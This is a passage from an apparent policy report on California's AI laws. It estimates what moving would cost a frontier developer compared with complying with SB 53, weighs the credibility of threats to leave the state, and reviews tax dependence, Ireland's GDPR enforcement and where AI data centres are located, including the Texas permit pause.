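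The same elasticity gives a rough estimate of how much research output an AI developer would lose by moving. If Austin's cluster were a fifth of the size of the Bay Area's, each researcher's output would fall by about 10 per cent. That loss would matter in a close race, but it is smaller than the Bay Area's reputation suggests. Patents from decades ago are an imperfect guide to AI research. A laboratory with thousands of researchers would also bring part of its cluster with it if those researchers agreed to move.

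### The contribution of the non-compete ban

California's refusal to enforce non-compete clauses may be one source of these benefits. Ronald Gilson, a law professor, argued in 1999 that this policy helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because engineers who changed jobs took their know-how with them.

*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) tested part of this argument with a monthly government survey of households. Among college-educated men in the computer industry, those in Silicon Valley changed employers about 40 per cent more often than the average monthly rate of roughly 2 per cent. Computer workers elsewhere in California also moved more often, which suggests that the state's ban on noncompete agreements is a cause. But Silicon Valley workers in other industries did not, although the same law covered them, so the ban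 seems to matter most in industries where changing jobs is already attractive.

Michigan provided something closer to an experiment in 1985, when its legislature repealed a ban on non-compete clauses, apparently without meaning to. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, found that inventors' job moves fell by about 8 per cent compared with states that had not changed their law. A later study by two of them and Jasjit Singh found that the change also drove inventors from Michigan to states that did not enforce the clauses.

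California's ban on noncompete agreements makes it harder for a laboratory to keep its staff but easier to recruit from competitors. A developer that moved to Texas could bar its researchers from joining a competitor for a reasonable period after they left. But it would have to persuade people in San Francisco to accept a restriction they don't have now and move to a city with fewer alternative employers.

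### Where AI companies are choosing to grow

The developers' recent decisions are more informative than old patent data, because these companies can afford to open offices almost anywhere. Maxwell (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Jony Ive Expand AI Hardware Venture* that in November 2026 OpenAI's hardware venture with Ive, Apple's former head of design, leased 115,000 square feet of office space in downtown San Francisco, enough for hundreds of people. The news appeared the day after California sued OpenAI. The company must have negotiated the lease before the lawsuit, but it was already under investigation when it did.

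Anthropic is growing in New York as well as in California. It has leased an entire 16-storey, 466,000-square-foot building in Manhattan, where it previously had 15,000 square feet, according to The Real Deal's *Anthropic finalizes Hudson Square 466K sf building lease* (2026). TMTPost's *消息称Anthropic扩张美国纽约办公室，员工规模将翻番至1000人* reports that the company plans to double its New York staff to 1,000 in 2026, and that the office was already its largest outside San Francisco. At 200 square feet per person, the new building would hold more than 2,000 people.

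OpenAI's British subsidiary was much smaller, averaging 110 staff in 2025. These figures and Google's decision to gather Gemini's managers in Mountain View suggest that the developers keep the core of their research in the Bay Area and add large offices elsewhere. The figures don't show how many of the new jobs in New York are in research.

Investment is even more concentrated, but the $122 billion that Bay Area companies raised for AI in 2025 is weaker evidence of the location's benefits than it seems. Investors send money to wherever the largest developers have their headquarters, so a few companies account for much of the total. Anthropic alone has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter's close reading of the share filing. A small start-up gains a lot from having investors nearby, but Anthropic could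 raise money from anywhere.

### How heavily a state can tax a cluster

Clusters of companies can change the usual outcome of tax competition, as Baldwin and Krugman showed in *Agglomeration, Integration and Tax Harmonization* (working paper 2002, journal article 2004). The usual theory predicts a race to the bottom, in which governments keep cutting taxes because companies go where taxes are lowest.

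Their model has two countries, north and south. Workers can't move between them, but entrepreneurs can, and each manufacturer needs one entrepreneur. Shipping manufactured goods between the countries is costly, so an entrepreneur gains from being where most customers are, and also from being where most goods are made, because living costs are lower there. Each entrepreneur who arrives makes the place more attractive to the next, and under the right conditions all of them end up in the north.

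An entrepreneur in the north then earns more than she would by moving south alone. Let Ω be the ratio of her real income in the north to what she would earn as the only entrepreneur in the south, before tax. If the tax rates are t in the north and t* in the south, she stays as long as:

(1 − t) × Ω ≥ 1 − t*

If entrepreneurs earn 1.1 times as much before tax in the north as in the south (Ω = 1.1), and the south taxes them at 20 per cent, the north can tax them at up to about 27 per cent before any of them leave. Baldwin and Krugman call the extra income that makes this possible an agglomeration rent.

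In the model, the north sets its tax rate first, knowing that the south can respond by cutting its own taxes to capture the whole cluster. The north therefore chooses a rate just low enough that the south would have to cut its taxes too far for the cluster to be worth winning. A monopolist similarly sets a price just low enough to keep a competitor out.

Taxing above the limit would be disastrous for the north. The rent exists only because the entrepreneurs are all there, so once some start to leave, the north becomes less attractive to the rest. Restoring the old tax rate might not bring them back.

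European taxes up to 2000 fit the model reasonably well. Baldwin and Krugman compared the continent's industrial core, including Germany and France, with Greece, Portugal, Spain and Ireland. Corporate taxes were a larger share of the economy in the core throughout, and the gap widened until the mid-1980s even as trade barriers fell. They admit this share is a crude measure of what companies pay.

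### From taxes to regulation

The central result also applies to regulation, because a company responds to what a rule costs it whether or not the state receives any money. California can therefore impose some location-based costs on AI developers that Texas doesn't. These costs count towards the same limit as everything else that makes the Bay Area expensive, including housing and taxes on staff, and nobody knows how much more California could add before reaching it.

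Most of SB 53 gives a developer little reason to leave California, because its publication duties would still apply after a move to Texas. By contrast, the entrepreneurs in the model would escape a tax entirely by moving south.

Unlike the taxes in the model, some rules also increase what a developer would lose by moving. The state's ban on non-compete agreements is a burden on employers, but it may be part of the reason so many researchers want to work in California.

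In the model, entrepreneurs cluster because shipping goods is expensive, and the rent from clustering disappears when trade becomes almost free. Sending an AI model's answers from San Francisco to Florida costs almost nothing, so developers do not stay in the Bay Area for its local customers. Their rent comes from access to researchers, and its size depends on how well people can work together at a distance. If researchers could work together as well remotely as in the same building, California's limit would fall towards zero. Google's recent reorganisation suggests this has not happened yet.

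The model also has many entrepreneurs, each too small to affect the cluster. But if Google or OpenAI moved its researchers, it would weaken the Bay Area for everyone else and strengthen the place it went to. A large developer therefore loses less by leaving than the model implies, and California should expect a lower limit for a company of that size.

### The cost of moving 4,000 people

A rough calculation shows how these benefits compare, over five years, with the cost of SB 53. The example is a hypothetical developer that moves all 4,000 of its Bay Area staff, half of them researchers, to Austin.

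Suppose 30 per cent of a developer's 4,000 staff refuse to move. Staff at OpenAI's British arm cost about £2.3 million each in 2025, mostly in salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). That is about $3 million, so $2 million a year is a cautious figure for a whole workforce. If replacing someone costs half that, the developer pays $1 million for each of the 1,200 people it loses, plus $100,000 to move each of the other 2,800.

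The move delays the company's work by three months. The calculation assumes that each month of delay costs the company about $616 million, Anthropic's average monthly operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent. The $616 million figure is probably too low for a company whose revenue had just grown by 45 per cent in three months.

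The last assumptions are that the researchers' output falls by 10 per cent in the smaller cluster, in line with Moretti's elasticity, and that this output is worth what the researchers cost.

| Item | Assumption | Cost over five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacing staff who refuse | 1,200 people at $1 million | $1.2 billion |
| Moving the others | 2,800 people at $100,000 | $0.3 billion |
| Delay | 3 months at $616 million | $1.8 billion |
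| Lower research output | 10 per cent of $4 billion a year | $2.0 billion |
| Total | | $5.3 billion |

SB 53 would cost a developer far less than moving. A compliance team of ten, paid at the same high rate, would cost $100 million over five years. Ten violations a year, each with the maximum penalty of $1 million, would add $50 million over the same period. Moving would cost about 35 times the combined $150 million.

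Even that comparison overstates the benefit of leaving, because the move would not save the company the full $150 million. If it saved a fifth of that, mainly on reports about internal models, the company would spend $5.3 billion to save $30 million. A company with Anthropic's cash could afford this, but would get very little in return.

The delay is the most important assumption. The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

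| Assumption | Range | Total cost of moving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of staff who refuse | 10 to 60 per cent | $4.6 billion to $6.4 billion |
| Cost of replacing each person | $0.5 million to $3 million | $4.7 billion to $7.7 billion |
| Fall in research output | 0 to 20 per cent | $3.3 billion to $7.3 billion |
| Delay | 0 to 12 months | $3.5 billion to $10.9 billion |

Even with every assumption at its lowest value, moving the researchers would cost $560 million, nearly four times the full cost of SB 53, including penalties. SB 53 is therefore not a good reason to move them under any plausible assumptions.

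### A rule that would reverse the result

Moving everyone would be worthwhile only if a rule cost this developer more than $5.3 billion over five years, or about $1.1 billion a year, and depended on where the research happens. A law that required state approval before anyone in California could train or test a powerful model might qualify. At $616 million a month, it would reach the threshold if it delayed the company's work by about seven and a half weeks a year.

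If time is more valuable, a shorter delay is enough to justify moving. Suppose each month of delay costs the developer half of its monthly revenue, or $2.8 billion. The move would then cost about $11.9 billion, but 26 days of approval delays a year would justify it. In a close race, a fairly short mandatory wait in California could make leaving worthwhile, particularly if competitors in other states didn't face one.

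A wait before selling a model to Californians would not have this effect. Moving also would not free a company from an injunction that a California court had already issued against it, such as a ban on certain tests.

However, a company that wanted to escape a rule about testing could move just a testing team of 200 instead of all 4,000 people. On the same assumptions about refusals and replacement, that would cost about $74 million, or $15 million a year, if the rest of the company could carry on without delay. Hiring a new team in an existing New York office might cost even less. California would therefore lose a particular kind of work to another state long before its rules became strict enough to drive out a headquarters.

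## Exit threats and the state's dependence on AI companies

In most of California's recent disputes over AI, companies and their allies have warned that developers would leave the state. Moving a laboratory's researchers would cost a developer far more than complying with SB 53. But legislators can't see a company's estimate of the cost of moving, and the state budget relies heavily on taxes from the technology industry.

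### The warnings over SB 1047

On 21 August 2024, a week before the State Assembly passed SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) sent Senator Scott Wiener a letter opposing the bill. The company argued mainly that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. It also warned that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

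That statement predicted that other people would leave and did not say that OpenAI would. Bloomberg reported at the time that OpenAI had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of regulatory uncertainty in California. Pausing talks is an easy way to show displeasure, and the company later leased more space in the city.

Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents San Jose in Congress, also suggested that companies might incorporate elsewhere or might not release their models in California. Incorporating elsewhere would have changed nothing, since none of the leading developers is incorporated in California. Withholding models would mean giving up customers in the state, and a company based in Seattle could make the same threat.

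Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He called the warning about departures a tired argument that the industry had also made against California's data privacy law. He added that leaving would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state.

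He was mostly right. Leaving might have made it harder for California to police tests on unreleased models, but OpenAI didn't rely on that distinction in its letter.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 did not mention companies leaving. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, even though smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that California need not wait for Congress.

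Governor Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 cited the number of leading AI companies in California, so he was clearly thinking about the industry's presence in the state. Earlier that month, he had told a technology conference that he was worried about the bill's chilling effect, especially on open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download. These developers objected that they could not shut down copies held by other people. Meta would have had the same problem if it were based in Texas.

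The law firm Goodwin attributes the veto to concern that the bill would hinder innovation by the state's leading AI companies. A rule can slow a company's work without driving the company out of the state, so this explanation isn't evidence that the exit warnings succeeded.

The bill's history before the veto also suggests that detailed objections had more effect than warnings about departures. Anthropic sent Wiener a list of proposed changes in July 2024, and he accepted several in mid-August. The amended bill dropped a planned state agency and reduced the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. OpenAI's letter arrived days later and did not lead to comparable changes.

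Fear that AI companies would leave the state was probably at most a secondary reason for the veto. Newsom may have given it more weight in private, but his public reasons made sense without it.

### How SB 53 became narrower

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes that legislators made to SB 53 in 2025 "to address opposition concerns". It did not say which opponent asked for which change. The table lists the most important changes, with an assessment of whether a developer could have avoided each original rule by leaving California.

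| Original provision | Final version | Could a developer have avoided the original by leaving? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent audits from 2030 | None | Probably not, for models offered to Californians |
| Heavier duties above $100 million in revenue | Heavier duties above $500 million | No |
| Attorney general can change who is covered | A state department makes annual recommendations to the legislature | No |
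| Some incidents reportable before they cause harm | Most reportable only after harm | Partly, for incidents in laboratories elsewhere |
| Developers publish assessments of risk from internal use | Developers send the state confidential summaries | Partly, for models used only elsewhere |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Employees only | Yes, by moving the contractors' work |

A threat to leave would have given companies the least leverage over the two best-known changes. A company that moved to Texas would still have faced the audits. The higher revenue threshold helped smaller developers and addressed the common objection that safety laws burden start-ups, but it did not help OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, which all earned far more than $500 million in 2025.

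The threat would have been strongest over contractors, but the bill's co-sponsor gave other reasons for that concession.

The bill's opponents were mainly trade associations. Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported the bill. The Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California appeared a few days after the main amendments and concerned the company's restructuring.

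Ordinary lobbying and Newsom's earlier veto explain most of the narrowing of SB 53. No public evidence links any particular change in the bill to a company's threat to leave California. New York also weakened its AI bill, by adopting most of California's text, so industry groups can evidently win concessions from a state where no frontier developer is headquartered.

### The tax that made billionaires move

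People left California over Proposition 40, a ballot measure that would have imposed a one-time 5 per cent tax on the wealth of the state's billionaires. A health workers' union sponsored it, mostly to pay for health care. Newsom opposed it and failed to reach a deal with the union before the June deadline for withdrawing it, according to Time (2026).

Voters rejected the measure on 3 November 2026. Six days later, the count was 52.9 per cent against and 47.1 per cent in favour, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). The union plans to try again in 2028, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026).

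The tax would have applied to anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote. The California Budget Center says the date was meant to stop billionaires from avoiding the tax by moving later, although a court might not have upheld it. The date also gave billionaires a deadline for leaving. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and the investor Peter Thiel left for Miami before the cutoff. Travis Kalanick, the former head of Uber, went to Texas, and Don Hankey, who made his fortune in car loans, went to Las Vegas.

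These moves made financial sense because someone worth $100 billion would have owed $5 billion, far more than the cost of a new house and legal fees. Unlike a developer trying to escape SB 53, a billionaire could also avoid the entire tax by moving before the deadline.

No frontier developer moved with its founders. Fortune (2026) reported that Page was converting his own businesses out of California, and Fox Business' *Google co-founder Sergey Brin joins California exodus* reported that an entity connected to Brin closed or moved 15 companies. Google stayed in Mountain View. Page and Brin no longer manage Google from day to day, so they could move to Florida without separating its managers from its researchers.

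Fortune wrote in March that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, had reportedly left California, but too late to avoid the tax. In October, however, Meta disclosed that he had committed to stay in the state for eight years, barring "material unforeseen circumstances". In exchange, he would receive non-voting shares that he could sell to pay a tax bill without losing control of the company. It is unclear how much of this arrangement survives the tax's defeat. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that leaving had "never crossed" his mind, according to Fortune (2026).

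The departures became part of the argument against the tax. The Hoover Institution estimated that the tax would raise about $30 billion instead of the union's $100 billion, partly because nearly 30 per cent of the wealth it targeted had already left. After accounting for future income tax lost as billionaires moved, Hoover estimated a net loss of $38.9 billion. Its voter guide, *PROP 40*, gives a net loss of $25 billion. A paper co-written by one of the measure's drafters estimated that the tax could still raise about $100 billion.

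Voters may have found the exit argument persuasive, but they also heard it much more often than the case for the tax. The main opposition committee raised more than $333 million, about ten times as much as supporters did. Brin gave $102 million of it, according to *California Prop 40 results* (Backus, 2026). He had left the state but could still spend heavily on its election, so he kept political influence there.

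### How much tax comes from AI

The same paper estimated that California's billionaires pay about $3.2 billion a year in state income tax, or 2.4 per cent of the total. The state gets much more from the technology industry's employees.

Large technology companies pay many employees partly in shares, delivered in instalments. California taxes each instalment as ordinary income when the employee receives it, based on that day's share price. The employer usually sells some of the shares and sends the proceeds to the tax authorities as withholding. If the share price doubles, so does the tax withheld on the same number of shares.

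The Legislative Analyst's Office, the California legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, tracks the income tax withheld from stock pay at ten large technology companies. In December 2025 the office estimated it at about $10 billion a year, or 10 per cent of all the income tax that Californian employers withhold. A year later it had reached about $14 billion, or 13 per cent, and accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the growth in withholding so far in 2026, according to the office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026). Withholding brings in about 70 per cent of the state's income tax, so stock pay at these ten companies provides roughly 9 per cent of the state's total income tax.

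That figure overstates California's dependence on frontier developers. The state's five most valuable technology companies are Apple, Google, Nvidia, Broadcom and Meta, and only Google and Meta are frontier developers. Apple's and Nvidia's employees would still pay tax if OpenAI left. But the figure excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and the capital gains tax that investors pay when they sell AI shares. The office has no separate estimate for AI, but it attributes much of the recent growth in income tax to the AI boom, including the "extraordinary pay packages" that companies offer AI researchers.

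The state's finances are weak despite this money. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) forecasts a deficit of $2 billion at the end of the 2027–28 fiscal year and much larger ones afterwards. The gap would be $15 billion a year by 2028–29, according to *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026). To close it, the state would have to reverse essentially every expansion of services since 2019–20 or impose a very large new tax. If share prices crashed in 2027, the annual deficit would reach about $35 billion. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, will have to account for these forecasts in his first budget.

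Most of this risk has little to do with relocation, because a crash would hurt the budget even if every company stayed in San Francisco. The loss from relocation would depend on where employees work. Suppose a developer moved 2,800 people, each paid $2 million a year, from the Bay Area to Texas. If they paid an average of 11 per cent in state income tax, California would lose about $600 million a year, or $3 billion over five years. That is only about 0.4 per cent of its income tax revenue, but the loss would be painful for a state already short of money. If the managers moved and the researchers stayed, the loss would be much smaller.

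### The Anthropic and OpenAI share listings

California officials hoped for a large tax windfall from the AI companies' initial public offerings. Facebook's 2012 listing, at a valuation of $104 billion, brought the state $1.3 billion, according to The Next Web's *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs*. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to list at close to $1 trillion each.

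The Next Web also explained why the windfall might be smaller than those valuations implied. At Facebook, many employees did not fully receive their shares until the company listed, so years of tax fell due at once. Newer companies often hand over shares as employees earn them and let employees sell some to investors before a listing, so the state collects much of the tax earlier. Wealthy shareholders can also borrow against their shares instead of selling them, which postpones capital gains tax, sometimes indefinitely.

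Newsom's administration left the listings out of its May 2026 revenue forecast. According to Sisney's *"Upside" and "downside" for May Revision estimates*, the administration called them an "upside risk" because it did not know when they would happen or at what price.

Anthropic went public in November, and the Legislative Analyst's Office attributes about $1 billion of that month's withholding to stock pay tied to the listing. That is less than Facebook's total, but Anthropic's figure covers only one month. The state will collect more as employees receive more shares and sell the ones they have.

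OpenAI expects to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). Attorney General Bonta is suing the company, and an injunction against some of its tests could lower its share price or delay the listing. Either would reduce the tax the state collects, so the lawsuit conflicts with the state's financial interest. Bonta sued twelve days after Kitson's report, so the prospect of that revenue did not stop him.

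### Why governments hold back

Political scientists have long debated whether governments go easy on companies because they need their investment. *Politics and Markets* (1977), by Charles Lindblom of Yale, made the classic argument that they do. Voters punish politicians when jobs disappear, but in a market economy private companies decide whether to invest, and governments can't order them to. Officials therefore try to keep companies willing to invest. In a later article, Lindblom described the market as a prison because companies automatically respond to unwelcome reforms by investing less when they expect lower profits, even if no one conspires or makes a threat.

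On this view, the lack of any recorded threat behind the narrowing of SB 53 proves little, since legislators may have anticipated one. But that makes the theory hard to test, because it can attribute any weak law to fear. It also has more trouble explaining strict laws. Vogel's *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) notes that American business lost many fights over regulation in the 1960s and 1970s, and finds that companies had less influence when the public took prosperity for granted. California might therefore regulate AI companies more gently after a crash than during a boom.

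Pepper Culpepper, in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), argued that companies are most likely to get their way on technical questions that few voters follow, because politicians depend on the companies' expertise and risk little by conceding. The late changes to SB 53 fit this account well. They appeared in print so close to the committee's hearing that some groups may not have had time to update their positions. Proposition 40 fits less well, because it was one of the year's most prominent campaigns and the billionaires still won.

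Culpepper and Raphael Reinke argued in a 2014 article on the 2008 bank rescues that how much a company can resist a government depends on what it needs from the government's territory, as well as on what the government needs from the company. The British government could not make HSBC join its rescue scheme because the bank earned most of its money abroad. Large American banks depended on the American market and had to accept their government's terms. The frontier developers need the Bay Area's researchers, which puts them closer to the American banks than to HSBC.

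### Ireland's experience with data protection

Ireland is probably the best test of whether a government that hosts technology companies regulates them leniently. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the lead regulator for a company operating across the EU is normally the one in the country where it has its main European base. For Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

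Ireland depends on ten companies, mostly American-owned, for more than half of its corporation tax. When the European Commission ruled in 2016 that Apple owed Ireland about €13 billion in unpaid tax, Ireland went to court to avoid collecting it, and lost in 2024.

Critics have accused the Irish regulator of similar reluctance over privacy. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported in 2021 that the regulator had left almost all its major European cases unresolved, and that year the European Parliament asked the European Commission to take legal action against Ireland for weak enforcement. In 2025 Ireland appointed a former Meta lobbyist, Niamh Sweeney, as one of its three data protection commissioners.

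The critics' strongest evidence comes from cases where other European regulators disputed Ireland's draft decisions. The GDPR lets a board of all the national regulators settle such disputes by vote.

| Case | Ireland's first proposal | Final fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WhatsApp, 2021, on informing users | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, 2023, on personalised advertising | €28 million to €36 million | €210 million |
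| Meta, 2023, on sending data to the United States | No fine | €1.2 billion |

The Irish regulator argues that it handles the largest and most complicated cases in Europe, against companies that contest every step, and that a rushed decision would fail in court. It also started with a small budget, which was under €2 million in 2014 and more than ten times that a decade later. In the Meta data transfer case, it had proposed ordering the company to stop the transfers, which might have cost Meta more than the fine.

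Ireland's Data Protection Commission has become much tougher. By 2026 it had imposed about €4 billion in GDPR fines, more than any other national regulator, although it had collected little of the money because companies were appealing. It fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 and TikTok €530 million in 2025, and no other regulator objected to either draft decision. Both companies kept their European headquarters in Dublin. OpenAI also chose Dublin for its main European office, after the commission had imposed several of its largest fines.

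The Irish case supports a limited version of the theory. Ireland proposed much smaller penalties than its neighbours wanted, as Lindblom would predict, but inexperience and a different reading of the law could also explain some of the gap. Luxembourg, which is smaller still, fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 even though Amazon has its European headquarters there. If Irish officials feared that large fines would drive companies away, that has not happened so far.

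California should be less vulnerable to exit threats than Ireland. Many companies chose Ireland for its low taxes, which other countries can copy more easily than the Bay Area's supply of researchers. California also has a large market, whereas Ireland has about five million people. But other EU countries could vote to raise the fines Ireland imposed on companies, while other US states cannot make California's attorney general enforce SB 53 more strictly and can only sue under their own laws.

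### When a threat to leave works

A threat to leave California is credible if leaving would remove the burden and be less burdensome than staying. Page and Brin met both conditions over the wealth tax, while OpenAI met neither over SB 1047. If a rule applied only to tests in California, a threat to move a single testing team would be more credible.

An official who doubts a threat may still give way to it. Let p be the chance that a company would leave over a provision, D the damage to the state if it did, and V the value of the provision. Counting only these effects, the official would drop the provision if:

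p × D > V

In the earlier example, D was $3 billion in lost tax over five years. If the official thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the company means its threat to leave, the expected loss is $30 million. An audit requirement would be worth keeping only if its benefits exceeded that amount. The Legislative Analyst's Office can estimate the lost tax fairly well, but nobody knows how to put a dollar value on an audit that might prevent a catastrophe. The official may also expect much more blame if a famous company leaves than if the state never audits it.

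Exit threats with little credibility should therefore work best against obscure provisions with uncertain benefits, especially when the budget is in deficit. They should work less well on an official like Bonta, who had a specific attack to investigate and a political reason to be seen acting on it.

California can reduce both p and D. OpenAI's written promise to stay has made any threat by the company to leave less believable. The Legislative Analyst's Office recommends putting any unexpected revenue into reserves or using it to repay debts, to protect against a market crash. Larger reserves would also make it easier for the state to hold its position when a developer threatens to leave.

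## Computing sites and subsidiaries outside California

The leading developers have their managers and most of their researchers in the Bay Area, but many of the computers that train their models are already outside California, in places like Memphis, Tennessee, and Abilene, Texas. An engineer in San Francisco can start and monitor a training run on machines more than a thousand miles away.

Developers also set up legally separate subsidiaries in other countries. A developer may therefore have its staff and parent company in California but its computers, or the subsidiary that did the work, elsewhere.

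### Where the computers are

Analysts usually measure an AI data centre by the electrical power available to its computing hardware. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 large AI data centres with a combined capacity of 15,700 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The five largest data centres had 28 per cent of the combined capacity.

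| Site | Location | Owner | Main users | Capacity (megawatts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceX | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 |

These figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about four in five of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The order also changes quickly. The same ranking put Colossus 2 second in early November. The largest sites under construction are outside California too. By 2028 Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts, OpenAI's in New Mexico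 1,750 and Meta's in Louisiana 1,632.

California's share of the tracked capacity is probably close to zero. Texas has 15 of the 99 sites, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. California isn't among these leading states, so it presumably has at most four sites, which would make up about 4 per cent of the total capacity if they were of average size. None of the sites in Epoch AI's more detailed June list appears to be in California.

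The state's share of all AI computing is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that in September its database covered about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and smaller sites are the hardest to find. California has many older data centres, especially around Santa Clara. If the state had a tenth of the untracked computing power, its share of the world total would be about 6 or 7 per cent, but the figure is more likely to be a few per cent. Developers have little reason to build their largest sites in California, because industrial electricity costs more than twice as much there as in Texas.

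### Renting from one another

Several developers rent most of their computers. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). The company also plans to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

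Some AI developers buy computing capacity from competitors. SpaceX agreed to supply it to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month and to Google for $920 million a month, according to IBTimes UK's *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute* (2026). Anthropic's contract runs until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to a summary by the investment site inter.capital.

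Renting computing sites in several states protects a developer from pressure by any one of them. Anthropic uses sites in Indiana, Mississippi, New York and Tennessee, so Tennessee could disrupt its work but couldn't stop it. A model's weights are files, which a company can copy to another site far faster than a regulator can revoke a permit.

### Power over machines and power over managers

A company building a data centre needs construction approval, a supply of electricity and often a permit for its own generators. For example, xAI needed an air permit from the county health department in Memphis to run gas turbines at its first Colossus site. The governments that grant these permissions have a kind of control over AI development that California mostly lacks.

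| What a government might want to do | Where the computers are | Where the headquarters is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent construction | Refuse a permit or a grid connection | Little it can do |
| Stop work at a running site | Cut the power or close the site, which affects every customer there | Ask a court to order the company to stop |
| Collect tax | Tax land, buildings and equipment | Tax salaries and employees' shares |
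| Inspect | Examine buildings, generators, chips and electricity use | Demand records and test results |
| Find out whether a model is dangerous | Learn very little from the hardware | Question the people who tested it |
| Change a decision to train or release a model | Has only indirect pressure | Regulate or sue the people who decide |

Controlling a computing site is too slow and imprecise a way to supervise individual models. Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, a standard AI chip from Nvidia. Each H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. If SpaceX used the whole site to train one model, it would pass SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations in about two days, and an official who had granted the site's permits months earlier would have no reason to notice.

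A host government does gain bargaining power once a company has built there. Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern in foreign-owned mines and oilfields in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Governments offered generous terms to attract investors, then demanded more once the investors could no longer take their money out. Data centres fit this pattern only partly, because the owner can't move the building or its power lines but can move the chips.

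Computing sites can also bring a model under another state's AI law. New York's RAISE Act will cover models developed or operating even partly in the state. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of Lake Mariner, a data centre in western New York. If Anthropic trained or ran a model there from 2027, the act would probably apply to that model even if all its users were in San Francisco.

### Texas and its data centre pause

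Texas is the usual example of a place where AI companies could escape Californian rules. Axios' *Gov. Greg Abbott calls for broad data center rules* (June 2026) described it as one of the friendliest states for data centres, with one of the most generous tax incentives. Governor Greg Abbott signed a law in 2015 that exempted large projects from sales tax for 20 years. About a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States is due to be built in Texas, according to CNN figures cited in Bickerton's *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (2026).

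Rural residents objected to data centers' effect on electricity and water supplies, and Abbott changed course during his campaign for re-election. In July he announced that the company Diode had abandoned a project in east Texas because it did not meet his directives or the community's expectations (Office of the Texas Governor's *East Texas Data Center Withdraws After Falling Short Of Governor Abbott’s Standards* (2026)).

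On 3 August Governor Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's main grid, and told regulators to hold up these projects until the audit was finished. Companies had asked to connect more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record peak demand, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The law firm Linklaters notes that the order did not affect data centres that were already operating.

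On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centre projects, but the regulator's automated filing system still approved some construction permits. After two advocacy groups discovered this in October, the regulator suspended 17 approvals and went back to paper applications, according to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026).

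Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an "immediate moratorium" on data centres. She had called his pause on permits a "scam" and predicted that he would lift it the day after the vote. His office notified the regulator on 13 November that the pause was over, and the regulator had resumed issuing permits by the 16th. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) also reported the end of the pause. One of the first approvals was for a gas-fired power plant to serve SpaceX's proposed $24 billion data centre at Starbase.

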